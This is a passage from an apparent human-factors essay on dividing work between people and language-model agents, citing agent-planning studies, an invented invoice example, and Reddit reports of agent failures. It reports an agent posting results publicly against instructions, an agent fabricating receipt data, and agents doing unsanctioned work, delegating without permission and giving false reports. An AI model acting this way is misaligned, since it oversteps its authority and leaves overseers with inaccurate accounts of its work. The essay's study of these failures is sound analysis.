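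The last two rows depend on a record of the subtasks that each agent has fully resolved, which Li and colleagues call its representative works. If an agent has already resolved a similar subtask, the problem is probably the wording, such as a pronoun with nothing to refer to. If no agent has, the subtask is probably too big. When the system answers a question completely, it adds the subtasks to the records of the agents that did them, leaving out near-duplicates. Through this feedback loop, past successes affect how the meta-agent words and divides later questions.

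On 292 test questions that required both lookup and calculation, the full system answered 43.7% correctly, compared with 39.6% for the best competing method. GPT-4o, the model behind all the agents, got 33.3% when it answered directly and 30.0% when it divided the questions and assigned the parts without any checks, so dividing the work without checks was slightly worse than not dividing it. Accuracy fell to 36.6% without the detector and 38.7% without the reward model, so in this test, checking the subtask list mattered at least as much as checking the assignments. The absolute scores come from an old model and are a poor guide to how current systems would perform.

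All the candidates for a subtask in this system are software. *Human Tool* (2026) includes a person. Its prompt has the model break down a task and mark each part for "AI execution" or "User participation". Extending Li and colleagues' method to people is an inference, and only part of the method carries over easily. Solvability still makes sense if the candidates include a clerk. But the reward model learned from many trial answers, and few clerks would agree to answer hundreds of sample subtasks to train one on their abilities. The three criteria also don't cover whether the tasks left to people form a coherent job, which Price and Pulliam asked of every allocation.

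### The difference stated formally

Notation makes the contrast with the classical procedure clearer. The comparison is an inference, though Li and colleagues write their planning problem similarly.

In the classical procedure, designers write a fixed set of tasks and then assign each one to a person or a machine. With n tasks, there are 2ⁿ possible allocations. In the robot-arm experiment by Mol and colleagues, for example, the two tasks were steering and pressing, so the researchers could test all four allocations.

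A language-model agent starts with a goal, g. At step k, it also has a state, sₖ, which is everything it has observed so far. The model uses both to produce a set of subtasks, Tₖ = D(g, sₖ), where D is the model's way of decomposing the goal. A person or system then allocates the subtasks. The results change the state to sₖ₊₁, and the model produces a new set, Tₖ₊₁.

| | Who writes the tasks | Set of tasks | Allocation |
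|---|---|---|---|
| Static allocation | Designers | T | a: T → {person, machine} |
| Dynamic allocation | Designers | T | aₖ: T → {person, machine} |
| Language-model agent | The machine | Tₖ = D(g, sₖ) | aₖ: Tₖ → {person, machine} |

Under dynamic allocation only the assignments change, but with an agent the tasks can change too. In Li and colleagues' system, a single function takes the question and the agents and returns pairs of a subtask and the agent that will do it, so the list of subtasks never exists without assignments.

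Dekker and Woods warned that automating one task changes the ones that remain. When an agent defines the subtasks, the choice of who does one can also determine which others exist. Suppose a clerk, not the agent, matches the payments to the invoices. The clerk may recognise the customer from an earlier phone call, and then "find out which of the two customers paid" never becomes a subtask.

Engineers can't recover a fixed T by running the agent once and writing down what it did, because D can produce different subtasks on each run. Anthropic reports that agents with identical starting points may take completely different valid paths, with one searching three sources and another ten. Many trial runs would be worth doing because they would reveal the common subtasks, but they would not guarantee a complete list.

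### Three separate problems

When an AI agent defines its own subtasks, function allocation faces three problems that are easy to confuse: nobody knows the tasks at design time, the tasks change during the work, and the agent decides where each task begins and ends while also being one of the parties that share the work. A system can have one of these problems without the others, and fixing one may not fix the others.

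Hancock and Scallen complained of a version of the unknown-task problem in ordinary machinery, where designers could at least keep adding tasks to the table. If an agent writes a full plan and then waits, the problem ends once the plan exists. Somebody can then read the list and assign each item, much as an analyst would have done months earlier.

How far the problem extends depends on how much of the planning people hand over. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes levels of autonomy by the stage at which the agent takes primary responsibility. At the lowest level, the agent only executes tasks. At the next, it also forms the tasks by turning a subgoal into actions someone can carry out. Above that, it breaks the goal into subgoals, and at the top two levels it interprets what the goal means. People own the goal at every level. The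 classical method should work more or less unchanged at the lowest level, because people still design and allocate the tasks.

Koh and colleagues found that their manager changed its graph during the work in 45.7% to 74.5% of cases across four sets of test tasks. On one set of web tasks, the average graph grew from 2.1 nodes to 4.3, so allocating only the initial nodes would have left about half of the final ones unassigned.

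An organisation could avoid this by forbidding changes to the plan, but the system may then complete fewer tasks. In a separate test on 36 desktop tasks, Koh and colleagues varied how much planning the manager could do, and nearly all of the benefit came from revising the plan. A single agent without a plan completed 25.0% of the tasks. An initial plan that the manager could not change raised this to 27.8%, or one more task. With a planning budget of five, the system completed 47.2%, and with a budget of ten, 58.3%.

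This test was small and used a weak model for the subagents, so the size of the effect may not hold elsewhere. The figures for changed graphs probably also overstate how often a new allocation decision was needed, because many of the added nodes were retries. In one task, the manager had to count the seats with extra legroom on a Ryanair flight, and it kept retrying until an attempt succeeded. Unlike a newly discovered dispute with a supplier, a fourth attempt at counting seats hardly raises a new question about whether a person should do the work.

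In the classical procedure, an analyst who will do none of the work divides it into tasks. When the machine writes the subtasks, it also determines which pieces of work can be handed to someone else. In Prasad and colleagues' method, for example, the planner splits a task only after the executor reports a failure. If the executor wrongly reports success, the task stays whole, and there is no smaller piece to give to someone who could do it better. The executor's reports closely matched the real outcomes in their tests, but language models are often overconfident.

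An agent that defines its own subtasks can also include work that nobody gave it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which the company told a model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the model also submitted them to a public software project.

All of this can happen even if the agent has no interest in keeping work for itself. The boundaries between subtasks may follow the wording of its instructions, the descriptions of the available agents or patterns in its training. Experiments are needed to find out whether people would draw similar boundaries, but the effect of any given set of boundaries on an allocation can be calculated.

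### One hundred invoices

Suppose a company has 100 invoices to process, 90 routine and 10 disputed. A person makes an error on 2% of the routine invoices and 5% of the disputed ones. The machine makes an error on 1% of the routine invoices and 40% of the disputed ones. These numbers are invented, and every error is equally serious. The company follows the simplest reading of the Fitts list, giving each unit of work to whichever is better at it.

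If all 100 invoices are one unit, the person's expected number of errors is 90 × 0.02 + 10 × 0.05 = 2.3. The machine's is 90 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.40 = 4.9, so all 100 invoices go to the person.

| How the invoices are cut | Person's expected errors | Machine's expected errors | Who gets the work | Total expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit of 100 | 2.3 | 4.9 | Person | 2.3 |
| Two units: 90 routine | 1.8 | 0.9 | Machine | |
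| Two units: 10 disputed | 0.5 | 4.0 | Person | 1.4 for both units |
| Ten suppliers, each with 9 routine and 1 disputed | 0.23 each | 0.49 each | Person, all ten | 2.3 |

Dividing the invoices into routine and disputed ones reduces the expected errors from 2.3 to 1.4, because the machine takes the routine ones. Dividing them by supplier produces ten units instead of two but leaves the expected errors at 2.3. Every supplier has the same mix of invoices as the whole, so the person is better at each unit and gets all the work again. The workers, the error rates and the allocation rule are the same in all three cases, so the difference in errors comes only from how the work is divided.

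In general, the rule's total is the sum, over all units, of the smaller of the two expected error counts. If the error rates stay the same and the company knows them, splitting a unit can never increase this total, but it reduces the total only if people would make fewer errors on some pieces and machines would make fewer on others. Asking an agent for more detailed subtasks therefore helps only if the added detail separates the work that suits people from the work that suits machines.

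Whoever divides the work into batches can also change who gets it, without breaking the rule that each batch goes to the better performer. With these error rates, the machine is better at any batch that contains more than 35 routine invoices for each disputed one. If an agent puts 72 routine invoices and two disputed ones into a batch, the machine's expected errors are 0.72 + 0.80 = 1.52 and the person's are 1.44 + 0.10 = 1.54. The batch therefore goes to the machine, including the two disputed invoices, a type it gets wrong 40% of the time. The person takes the other 26 invoices, and the company's total expected errors are 2.28, slightly fewer than if the person handled everything. Someone who checked only whether each batch had gone to the better performer would find no problem.

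The good cut also depends on sorting the invoices accurately. Each disputed invoice that the machine mistakes for a routine one adds 0.35 expected errors, the difference between 40% and 5%. Two such mistakes bring the total to 2.1, and three bring it to 2.45, which is worse than leaving the whole job to the person. Sorting is also a task, and it must be allocated before the others can be. If the agent sorts the invoices as part of its planning, people may not notice that sorting is a task.

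Dekker and Woods would question the assumption that the error rates stay the same. A clerk who sees only disputed invoices might have more time for each one, or might become less familiar with that supplier's normal invoices. If the clerk's error rate on disputed invoices rose from 5% to 14%, the advantage of sharing the work would disappear.

### Comparison with older planning software

Planning programs were producing subtasks at run time decades before language models, so someone might object that none of this is new. Prasad and colleagues place their method in this tradition and mention hierarchical task networks, which date back to the 1970s. Designers of such software write a library of methods, each for breaking down one kind of task under specified conditions. The program then chooses and combines methods to suit the situation.

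For the invoices, a designer might write two methods for "resolve a mismatch". If the amounts differ, the program requests a corrected invoice. If the customer is uncertain, it refers the question to a clerk. The tasks change during the work, and no designer can predict the exact sequence of steps on a particular morning. But every step comes from the library, so the designers can allocate each kind of task before the program runs. They also set the boundaries between tasks when they wrote the methods.

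The objection is therefore right about changing tasks, but the other two problems remain. A language model writes its subtasks in ordinary language and does not need a library of methods, which Prasad and colleagues name as the difference between their work and the older planners. An agent can so attempt jobs for which nobody has written methods, but for the same reason, designers have no set L to allocate.

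Not every system that uses a language model defines its own subtasks. Li and colleagues mention earlier systems in which several agents follow standard operating procedures based on the experience of human professionals, for example in software development. Designers can allocate the steps of such a procedure in the classical way because people, rather than the model, wrote it.

A better form of the objection is that agents do have a finite library, their tools. However the payments agent words its subtasks, it can affect the world only by calling programs that its designers connected, such as the database or the email account. The designers could allocate those calls in advance, for example by requiring a person to approve certain ones, but a tool call is often the wrong unit. The agent uses the same email tool to remind a customer about an overdue invoice and to concede a disputed one.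 Assigning "send an email" to the machine lets it do both, while assigning it to a person means a clerk must handle every reminder.

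## Do agents divide work the way people do?

If agents broke jobs down much as people do, an analyst could plan for an agent by watching people do the job and listing their steps. The list would miss some subtasks, but perhaps not many. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) made what they describe as the first direct comparison of people and agents. They hired 48 people, three for each of 16 computer tasks, and gave the same tasks to four agents.

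The tasks covered data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They included matching invoices, checking attendance records and designing a company's web page. The people were freelancers who had done similar work, and they could use any software they liked. The agents were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of the open-source agent OpenHands, one running GPT-4o and the other Claude Sonnet 4. All date from 2025 or earlier.

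### Turning recordings into steps

A recording of computer work is mostly clicks and key presses. Even after the researchers merged repeated ones, the average person's recording contained 981 actions, while the average agent's contained 34. To compare them, Wang and colleagues turned each recording into a sequence of named steps:

1. A program compared consecutive screenshots and marked a boundary wherever the picture changed sharply, such as when a worker switched from a browser to a spreadsheet.
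2. A language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, merged neighbouring segments that belonged together. Adjusting a column's width and adding borders, for example, became one step, "apply formatting to data sheet".
3. The model wrote a goal for each step, starting with the smallest pieces and combining them into larger ones.
4. The model matched the steps of one workflow with those of another, and the researchers corrected the matches by hand.

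The result resembles the tree in hierarchical task analysis, except that the model built it from the bottom up, after the worker had finished the job.

The main score is the percentage of steps, counting both workflows, that have a match in the other. For example, if a person takes six steps and an agent takes four, and five of the person's steps match the agent's four, then nine of the ten steps have a match and the score is 90%. Two of the person's steps can match a single step of the agent's without lowering the score. The score therefore shows whether both did the same work, but it is a poor measure of whether they divided it at the same points. Those points determine the units of work that a company could hand to someone else.

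In their main text, Wang and colleagues report that people and agents shared 83.0% of their steps and did the matching steps in the same order 99.8% of the time. Their detailed results are more mixed:

| Workflows compared | Steps that match |
|---|---|
| Two people | 83.5% |
| Two agents | 70.2% |
| A person and an agent, all pairs | 74.6% |
| A person working without AI and an agent that reached the end of the task | 84.4% |

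The 83.0% is also the simple average of the five skill scores. Those scores are too high to be consistent with the 74.6% for all pairs, so they probably cover only the selected pairs in the last row. Agents that reached the end agreed with people about as closely as people agreed with one another, and agents in general agreed with people somewhat less.

Some of this agreement probably came from the instructions. One task told workers to clean, analyse and visualise some data and then make slides and a script, so anyone following it would produce roughly those steps in that order. A person and an agent could also appear to have done the same step, going by its name, when they had done different things. In one case, the extracted workflow contained a step for getting data from five receipts, but the agent had made up the five entries.

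### Different methods within the same steps

Wang and colleagues found much less agreement when they compared the smaller steps within each pair of matching steps. The agents' smaller steps matched 34.9% of the ones taken by people who wrote programs for the job, but only 7.1% of the ones taken by people who didn't.

The agents used programs for nearly everything, including visual work. People made slides in PowerPoint and designed web pages by browsing templates and moving elements on a canvas. One version of OpenHands wrote the web page in HTML, while the other drew a picture of a page with a graphics program. ChatGPT Agent used an image generator.

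Under Annett and Duncan's stopping rule, an analyst adds detail where failure is likely or costly. An analyst who had watched people would take that detail from their methods, and most of it would be wrong for an agent. The list of steps would then be least reliable in its most detailed parts, where the analyst had taken the most care.

People's steps also changed when they used AI. Those who used it for a single step, such as getting ideas for a logo, still matched 76.8% of the steps of people working without AI, and finished 24.3% faster. Those who had AI do the whole task matched only 40.3%, because they spent their time reviewing and correcting its work, and they were 17.7% slower. Dekker and Woods predicted this kind of change, but the evidence is thin. About a quarter of the 48 workflows involved AI, and a quarter of those used it for the whole task, so the whole-task figures come from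 about three people. Wang and colleagues add that these people may have been less skilled to begin with.

### Quality, speed and cost

The researchers scored the results with programs that checked several points in each task. People averaged 84.6% and the agents 47.3%, with agent scores ranging from 34.5% for OpenHands with GPT-4o to 53.0% for Manus.

| Skill | Steps shared by people and agents | People's success | Agents' average success |
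|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 90.0% | 91.7% | 25.0% |
| Computation | 88.0% | 71.5% | 49.3% |
| Data analysis | 84.5% | 82.3% | 52.1% |
| Writing | 80.3% | 94.4% | 64.6% |
| Design | 72.1% | 91.7% | 60.6% |

Agents shared the most steps with people in engineering, where the agents did worst, and the fewest in writing and design, where they did better. This is not evidence that copying people does harm, because there were only two to four tasks per skill and the shared steps were probably measured on the more successful agents. It does show that an agent can follow a familiar list of steps and still fail at them. In engineering, agents often had trouble setting up software or starting a server, which are small parts of a plan that would look ordinary to people.

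On tasks that both a person and an agent completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time. People charged an average of $24.79 per task, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4. The agents' costs don't include paying someone to check their work, and that check would be hard to skip when some of the figures might be invented.

Wang and colleagues also describe a mixed team. Manus had failed a data-analysis task because it got stuck finding the files. In a second run, a person found the files first, and Manus then completed the analysis correctly, 68.7% faster than a person working alone. This figure comes from a single case rather than an average over many teams, and the description does not make clear whether it includes the time the person spent finding the files.

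The example does support one form of function allocation. The researchers gave the person the step that the agent did badly, roughly in line with the Fitts list, but they knew which step that was because they had watched the agent fail. A company could do the same for a job that it repeats every month, if it notices the first failure and can tolerate it.

### Dividing work among several agents

Researchers can test the effect of dividing a job more easily with software because they can run the same task many times. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. They used nine models, the strongest being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and kept the tools, instructions and total computation the same. Their April 2026 revision covers 260 combinations of model, team and task set.

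In a centralised team, an orchestrator divides the work and checks the results. Agents in a decentralised team discuss the task with one another, and a hybrid team does both. Independent agents never communicate, and the system simply joins their outputs together. The largest gain was on financial analysis and the largest loss on PlanCraft, a set of crafting tasks from the game Minecraft:

| Arrangement | Success on financial analysis | Success on crafting |
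|---|---|---|
| One agent | 34.9% | 56.8% |
| Independent | about 55% | 17.0% |
| Decentralised | 60.9% | 33.2% |
| Centralised | 63.1% | 28.2% |
| Hybrid | 60.4% | 34.6% |

The headline figures, a gain of 80.8% and a loss of 70.0%, are relative changes from the single agent's score, and they come from different kinds of team. The centralised team's results ranged from a gain of 80.8% to a loss of 50.3%. The 70.0% loss came from the independent agents, which Kim and colleagues included to see what happens when agents simply work in parallel.

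Their examples suggest why the results differ. In financial analysis, one agent could study regulatory news while a second read company filings and a third assessed the effects on operations, and none had to wait for the others. To craft a stone wall in the game, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The first two subtasks were unnecessary, because looking up a recipe is instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. The team used up its limited computation on messages about these subtasks.

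A poor division of work was therefore part of the problem, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect, because adding agents also left each one with less computation and added messages and checks. The single agent's starting score may matter too. Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, although their statistical model gave only suggestive evidence for this after they corrected for multiple tests. The single agent was below that level on financial analysis and above it on crafting. But the starting score can't fully explain the results, because on a set of command-line tasks the single agent scored 34.4%, about the same as on financial analysis, and the centralised team still did 19.2% worse.

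A cleaner test would change only how the work is divided. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) describes a pilot of this kind for working out value-added tax, which keeps the orchestrator the same and varies only how subtasks are grouped among the agents. But the designers fixed the order of the subtasks in advance, so the pilot is closer to the classical procedure than to an agent that plans its own subtasks.

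Kim and colleagues' results provide little evidence about dividing work between agents and people, because no people took part and, in the main experiments, every member of a team ran the same model. In the 100-invoice example, the whole benefit of a good division came from giving each kind of invoice to whoever handled it better, which is impossible when all the workers are alike. The financial teams gained from searching in parallel and checking one another's results. A clerk could help with the checking, but would also need time to read the case and might not be available when the agent asked. Kim and colleagues measured neither of these effects.

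### Failures that users report

Agents in everyday use also do work nobody asked for, or do requested work in ways their users had ruled out. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities. Most of the large communities were about coding, and the posts cover whatever agents people were using at the time.

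The researchers built categories by reading posts themselves, then had GPT-5.1 look for missing ones. This added six, and they ended up with 23 categories in seven groups. GPT-5.1 then sorted the whole collection and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. In a check against human labels, nearly everything it flagged was correct, but it missed about a third of the failures.

The largest group of failures (29.0%) involved wasting resources or stopping at the wrong time, such as an agent running for hours without progress. Failures to follow instructions or plans made up 26.8%, false reports by the agent 17.3%, and overstepping or misjudging its authority 15.7%. The other three groups were poor social behaviour (6.8%), exposing private information (2.5%) and gaming a test or target (1.9%).

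Several categories bear directly on how an agent divides or carries out its work:

| Failure | What the agent does | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction violation | Ignores an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Execution deviation | Departs from the expected or agreed plan | 11.5% |
| Unsanctioned scope expansion | Does work outside the task | 7.5% |
| Planning failure | Writes an unexpected or needlessly complicated plan | 1.8% |
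| Role boundary violation | Acts outside its role, such as by editing when asked only for advice | 0.8% |
| Unsanctioned delegation | Starts unnecessary subagents or gives them too much access | 0.6% |

Users reported agents departing from a plan more than six times as often as they reported bad plans. In one complaint about a bad plan, the agent kept proposing a new email service when the company already had one. A person can spot that mistake by reading the plan, but reading it doesn't help if the agent later does something else. This limits what people can achieve by editing plans, even when the plan is good.

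The percentages are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often agents fail. In July and August 2026, Mittal and colleagues gave 73 experienced users short descriptions of failures and asked which ones they had met. How often a failure appeared on Reddit was almost unrelated to how many participants had experienced it. Participants also tended to think that the most serious failures were the hardest to notice, and they considered unsanctioned delegation both serious and hard to notice. An agent that delegates without permission changes the allocation of work, and its user may never find out.

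Complaints that agents didn't follow instructions or plans fell from 31.4% to 20.7% of all complaints over the 18 months. Newer agents may follow instructions and plans better, or people may have given them longer jobs and complained more about other problems.

### Variation between runs

Even an analyst who studied one agent closely would need to know whether it works the same way each time. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran each of six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email, looking up its sender and scheduling a meeting. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, a smaller version of each, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B. The simulated tools always gave the same answer to the same request, so any variation came from the models.

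To compare two runs, Yagubyan counted the changes needed to turn one sequence of tools into the other, divided that count by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracted the result from one. If one run finds the email, looks up the sender and schedules the meeting, and another skips the middle step, the similarity is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. The average similarity was 0.87. Agreement on what the agents entered into the tools, such as search terms and dates, was lower, at 0.69. For deliberately vague requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", the two scores fell to 0.79 and 0.52.

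An analyst who watched a few runs could therefore predict fairly well which tools the agent would use, but less well what it would use them for, such as whether it would email a customer a reminder or a concession. However, many of the differences in how the agent used its tools were trivial, such as the format of a date, and Yagubyan found that these differences did not predict failure. Failure was more common when the choice of tools varied between runs. The half of the cases with the more consistent tool choices were correct 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for the other half.

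Yagubyan also found that 60% of the first differences between runs appeared in the first two steps, and suggested monitoring those steps. But even the hard tasks needed only three tool calls on average, so there were few later steps in which runs could diverge. An agent that works for hours might behave differently.

Newer models vary too. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports 8,000 runs, with an average of 2.3 different action sequences per task for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 3.2 for Gemini 3 Pro and 4.2 for the older Llama 3.1 70B. Consistency did not guarantee correct answers. In 52 of the 61 cases where a model behaved consistently on a hard task, its answers were scored as wrong.

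Engineers can reduce variation by lowering a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words. At zero, the model always picks the most likely word. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) warns that even this doesn't ensure consistent behaviour, partly because small differences in hardware and rounding can change a choice. In *ContractBench* (2026), a test of 25 models at temperature zero, three runs gave the same result for 86.6% of model-task pairs, but two runs can reach the same result by different steps.

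An early difference between two runs can also cause later ones because, as *GraphACM* (2026) points out, the agent no longer acts under the same conditions once the runs diverge. In the earlier notation, the subtasks are D(g, sₖ), so they can change because D varies or because the state sₖ is different. If the payments agent searches by customer name in one run and by invoice number in the next, it will see different records and may then create different subtasks, even if it would always respond to the same records in the same way. *GraphACM* proposes comparing runs only where they reach the same state, which separates the two causes.

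Designers can also remove some of the agent's choices. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) gives the example of fetching eight web pages, summarising each and writing a report. A model that chooses each step as it goes might stop early or repeat a page, but a three-line loop in a program would visit all eight. Designers could allocate those steps in advance, as with the standard operating procedures mentioned earlier.

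### What an analyst could still predict

For a job with a settled procedure, the procedure's main stages are a reasonable starting list of the subtasks an agent will choose. Wang and colleagues found close agreement between agents and people in data analysis, engineering and computation, but agreement in design was not significantly above the 50% they treated as chance. An analyst planning for the payments agent could therefore expect it to open the records, match payments with invoices and correct the mismatches, but would have much less basis for predicting its steps if the job were to design a new invoice.

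The analyst would also need to add steps that people seldom take. Most of the agents installed software before starting and checked that their output files existed. ChatGPT Agent searched the web more often than the other agents, and Manus checked with the user more often than the others. A few trial runs would show which steps an agent tends to add, but the analyst would have to repeat the runs when the company changed to a new model.

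Some steps that people take would disappear if agents did the work. People went back to the instructions during long tasks. Two of the three people who designed the web page also made versions for phones and tablets as well as laptops, but none of the agents did. The instructions hadn't asked for the extra versions, so an analyst who listed only what the instructions required would not notice that this work was lost when an agent replaced the designer.

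Workarounds are the hardest to predict. One agent had trouble reading the company reports that its user had supplied, so it searched the web for other copies. A list of steps made by watching people would not include this search, because people could open the files. Both this agent and the one that invented the contents of the receipts needed help at a point where a person would have had no difficulty, so an analyst who had watched only people would have had no reason to plan a handover there.

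## Can later human-factors methods cope with tasks not known in advance?

Researchers have developed many alternatives to the Fitts list since 1951. Some let tasks move between people and machines during the work, some deal with the effort of coordinating the two, and some begin with a system's purpose instead of its tasks. Most predate language-model agents. They can help with an agent that writes its own subtasks only if the analyst can use them without a list of those subtasks. Each method therefore needs to be checked for what the analyst has to know before work starts.

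### Dynamic allocation

Whether a person or a machine does a task better can change during the day. An air traffic controller who chooses the landing order well on a quiet morning may be overloaded by noon, when a program would be safer. According to *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013), researchers originally hoped that dynamic allocation would always leave some tasks to people because they needed sophisticated judgement, and others to machines because they needed extreme precision. Software would assign the tasks in between to whichever person or machine was available.

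Reallocating functions between people and machines during the work has proved hard, because the two share many functions and moving one function changes the work around it. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), who had built systems that do this, say in *Coactive Design* that the main challenge is deciding what to adjust and when. Frequent changes can also make the work less predictable for people, who have to keep track of which tasks are currently theirs.

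A language-model agent adds a more basic problem, which is that it may meet tasks its designers did not foresee. Designers could have the payments agent take over small disputes whenever more than 20 are waiting for the clerk, because disputes are a foreseeable part of the job, but they would have no such rule for two customers with the same name. Ratings of the agent's ability would not help either because, as Bradshaw and colleagues point out, a machine is competent only relative to a fixed set of tasks and goals. For example, a home thermostat works very well without supervision but would make a poor outdoor sensor in Antarctica.

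A recent version of dynamic allocation adds trust. In *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function*, Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024) simulated four agents exploring a maze with red squares, which were tokens for an agent whose role was to collect them but traps for some of the others. The researchers scored each role from 0 to 3 on four functions: moving through the maze, helping teammates, gathering tokens and communicating.

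Trust in each agent then rose or fell during the mission, depending on whether the agent could perform a function, how predictably it succeeded, and whether it kept to the team's goals and limits. If teammates had lost trust in the most capable agent, a function could go to the next best. Baber and colleagues report that trust changed as they expected, but they give no figures for whether reallocating work this way helped the team.

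Their scores also show how much such a scheme depends on the initial list. Only the collector scored above zero for gathering tokens, so no one else could take over that function, however little they trusted the collector. The four functions stayed the same throughout. Trust scores might still help with a new subtask that resembles an old one, although this is an inference. For example, if the payments agent had often confused customers before, the clerk might get the next ambiguous payment. But a person or program would first have to recognise the resemblance, as Li and colleagues' system does by comparing a new subtask with those its agents have completed.

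### Playbooks

In 2007, Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed a "playbook", named after the collections of set moves that sports teams practise. A person calls a plan by name, and the machine fills in the steps from a task model they share. The person can leave nearly everything to the machine or specify particular steps and limits. For example, someone controlling several drones might call "search this area" and add that one drone must stay north of the river.

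This is a partial precedent for giving an agent a goal, because the machine works out the steps after the person calls the plan. A clerk could similarly tell the payments agent to "reconcile last month" and not to contact any customers. But a playbook's steps come from a model that designers wrote, like the library of methods in older planning software, so the designers still have to know the possible steps in advance.

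If a language model replaced the shared task model, the clerk could still call the plan by name but would know much less about what it might involve. Stating limits along with the goal would probably be the most useful habit to keep, because a limit such as "do not contact any customers" applies even to subtasks that neither the clerk nor the designers thought of.

### Taskwork and teamwork

Johnson and colleagues give the example of a blind person with a guide dog. The dog can find a safe path, but the person now has to tell it where to go, a task that did not exist before. Engineers at the Georgia Institute of Technology generalized this by separating taskwork (the work itself) from teamwork (the extra work of coordinating those who do it) and arguing that every allocation of taskwork creates its own teamwork.

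In one of their examples, a pilot controls an airliner's pitch by hand while an automatic throttle controls its speed. Pitch and speed affect each other, so when the throttle changes the speed, the pitch changes too and the pilot has to compensate. An analyst who rated the pilot and the throttle separately would miss this work, much as with steering and pressing in the robot-arm experiment.

The Georgia Tech engineers did not look for the best possible allocation. They set out five requirements that any allocation should meet:

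1. Each person or machine can perform every function assigned to it.
2. Each can perform all of its functions together, including at the busiest moments. An autopilot may reduce a pilot's average workload and still need a burst of programming when a controller changes the route.
3. The allocation needs only a reasonable amount of teamwork. Badly timed interruptions and long waits are signs that it needs too much.
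4. The allocation suits the way the work unfolds. It fits established procedures and leaves people room to adapt when something unexpected happens.
5. Designers choose the allocation deliberately, and early enough to change the technology.

The Fitts list deals only with the first requirement. The second also covers whether a person's functions form a coherent role. They often don't when engineers automate everything they can and leave people with the rest. An agent that asks for help only when it is stuck could have the same effect. Within ten minutes, a clerk might have to identify a customer, answer a tax question and repair a damaged file. Each request might be easy, but together they would make a poor job that nobody had designed.

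Many of these problems appear only when the work is under way, so the engineers used simulation. Eric Johnson's report to NASA, *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, covers a project that ran from 2006 to 2010 and simulated an airliner approaching an airport. The project compared four allocations, from highly automated to mostly manual, in a routine descent, a late descent, an unexpected change of route and an unexpected tailwind. It also varied how the simulated pilot organised the work and how much the pilot could take on at once, which made 144 combinations.

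The eight measures included the pilot's workload, interruptions by the automation, the coherence of each role and the success of the flight. To run the simulation, the analysts had to write down every action beforehand, along with the information it used or changed. For example, "Control airspeed" reads the airspeed and changes it. A tailwind could affect when the pilot had to act, but it could not add an action missing from the model. Although the report's title refers to dynamic allocation, the project left simulating it for future work.

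A company could avoid writing such a model by running the real agent on test cases and recording how often it interrupted the clerk, how long each waited for the other, and how many requests arrived at once. Testers could then measure teamwork without first listing the taskwork. This is an inference from the engineers' method. The tests would miss teamwork caused by any subtask that didn't come up.

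### When authority and responsibility separate

When a manager gives work to a colleague, the colleague usually takes on both the authority to do it and at least part of the responsibility for the outcome. Designers who give work to a machine often consider only whether it can do the work. The machine then has the authority to act while a person remains responsible for the outcome. David Woods called this the "responsibility–authority double bind" in 1985.

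The usual result is more monitoring. In Eric Johnson's simulation, the pilot had to monitor the automation whenever it carried out a function for which the pilot was responsible. A pilot who can't tell whether the automation is right can only choose whether to trust it. Investigators may later call a wrong choice human error, even though the allocation made it likely.

The 100 invoices from the earlier example illustrate how much time monitoring can take. Suppose a clerk takes three minutes to process an invoice, or 300 minutes for all 100. If the agent processes the 90 routine ones, the clerk needs only 30 minutes for the 10 disputed ones. But if the clerk still answers for all 100 and spends two minutes checking each of the agent's 90, the checking adds 180 minutes, which brings the total to 210 and removes two thirds of the apparent saving. The times are invented, but any count of who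 processes each invoice would leave out the checking.

When an agent writes its own subtasks, it also affects how much a person has to monitor. Each subtask that the agent creates and then does itself is one more thing the person is responsible for, perhaps without knowing that it exists. The engineers' fifth requirement is the hardest to meet here, because designers can't deliberately allocate a function they don't know about, although they can decide how the agent should treat people in general.

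### Coactive design

Coactive design is a method for deciding how people and robots should support each other. Johnson and colleagues start from the ways people and robots depend on each other. Some of these are "hard", meaning the work can't go ahead without help, as when a robot has to move something too heavy for it to lift. Others are "soft", meaning the team could manage without the help but works better with it, as with a warning or a progress report.

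For each dependence they choose to support, designers work out who needs to observe, predict and direct whom. A person might need to see what the robot has detected, know when it will ask for help and be able to change what it does next. The robot may need the same from the person. Too much information can also cause trouble.

The main tool is the interdependence analysis table. Its left-hand columns hold a hierarchical task analysis and the abilities that each subtask requires. The other columns set out the possible teams, with one member doing the work and the others in support. The analyst rates each of them with a colour:

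| Colour | Member doing the work | Member in support |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with full reliability | Could make the work more reliable |
| Orange | Can do part of it but needs help | Must help for the work to succeed |
| Red | Can't do it | Can't help |

A row for the payments agent might look like this, with ratings invented for illustration:

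| Required ability | Agent does it | Clerk supports | Clerk does it | Agent supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell which of two customers with the same name made a payment | Yellow: may choose the wrong one | Yellow: may recognise the payment | Green: can check the records and phone the customer | Green: can collect the records faster |

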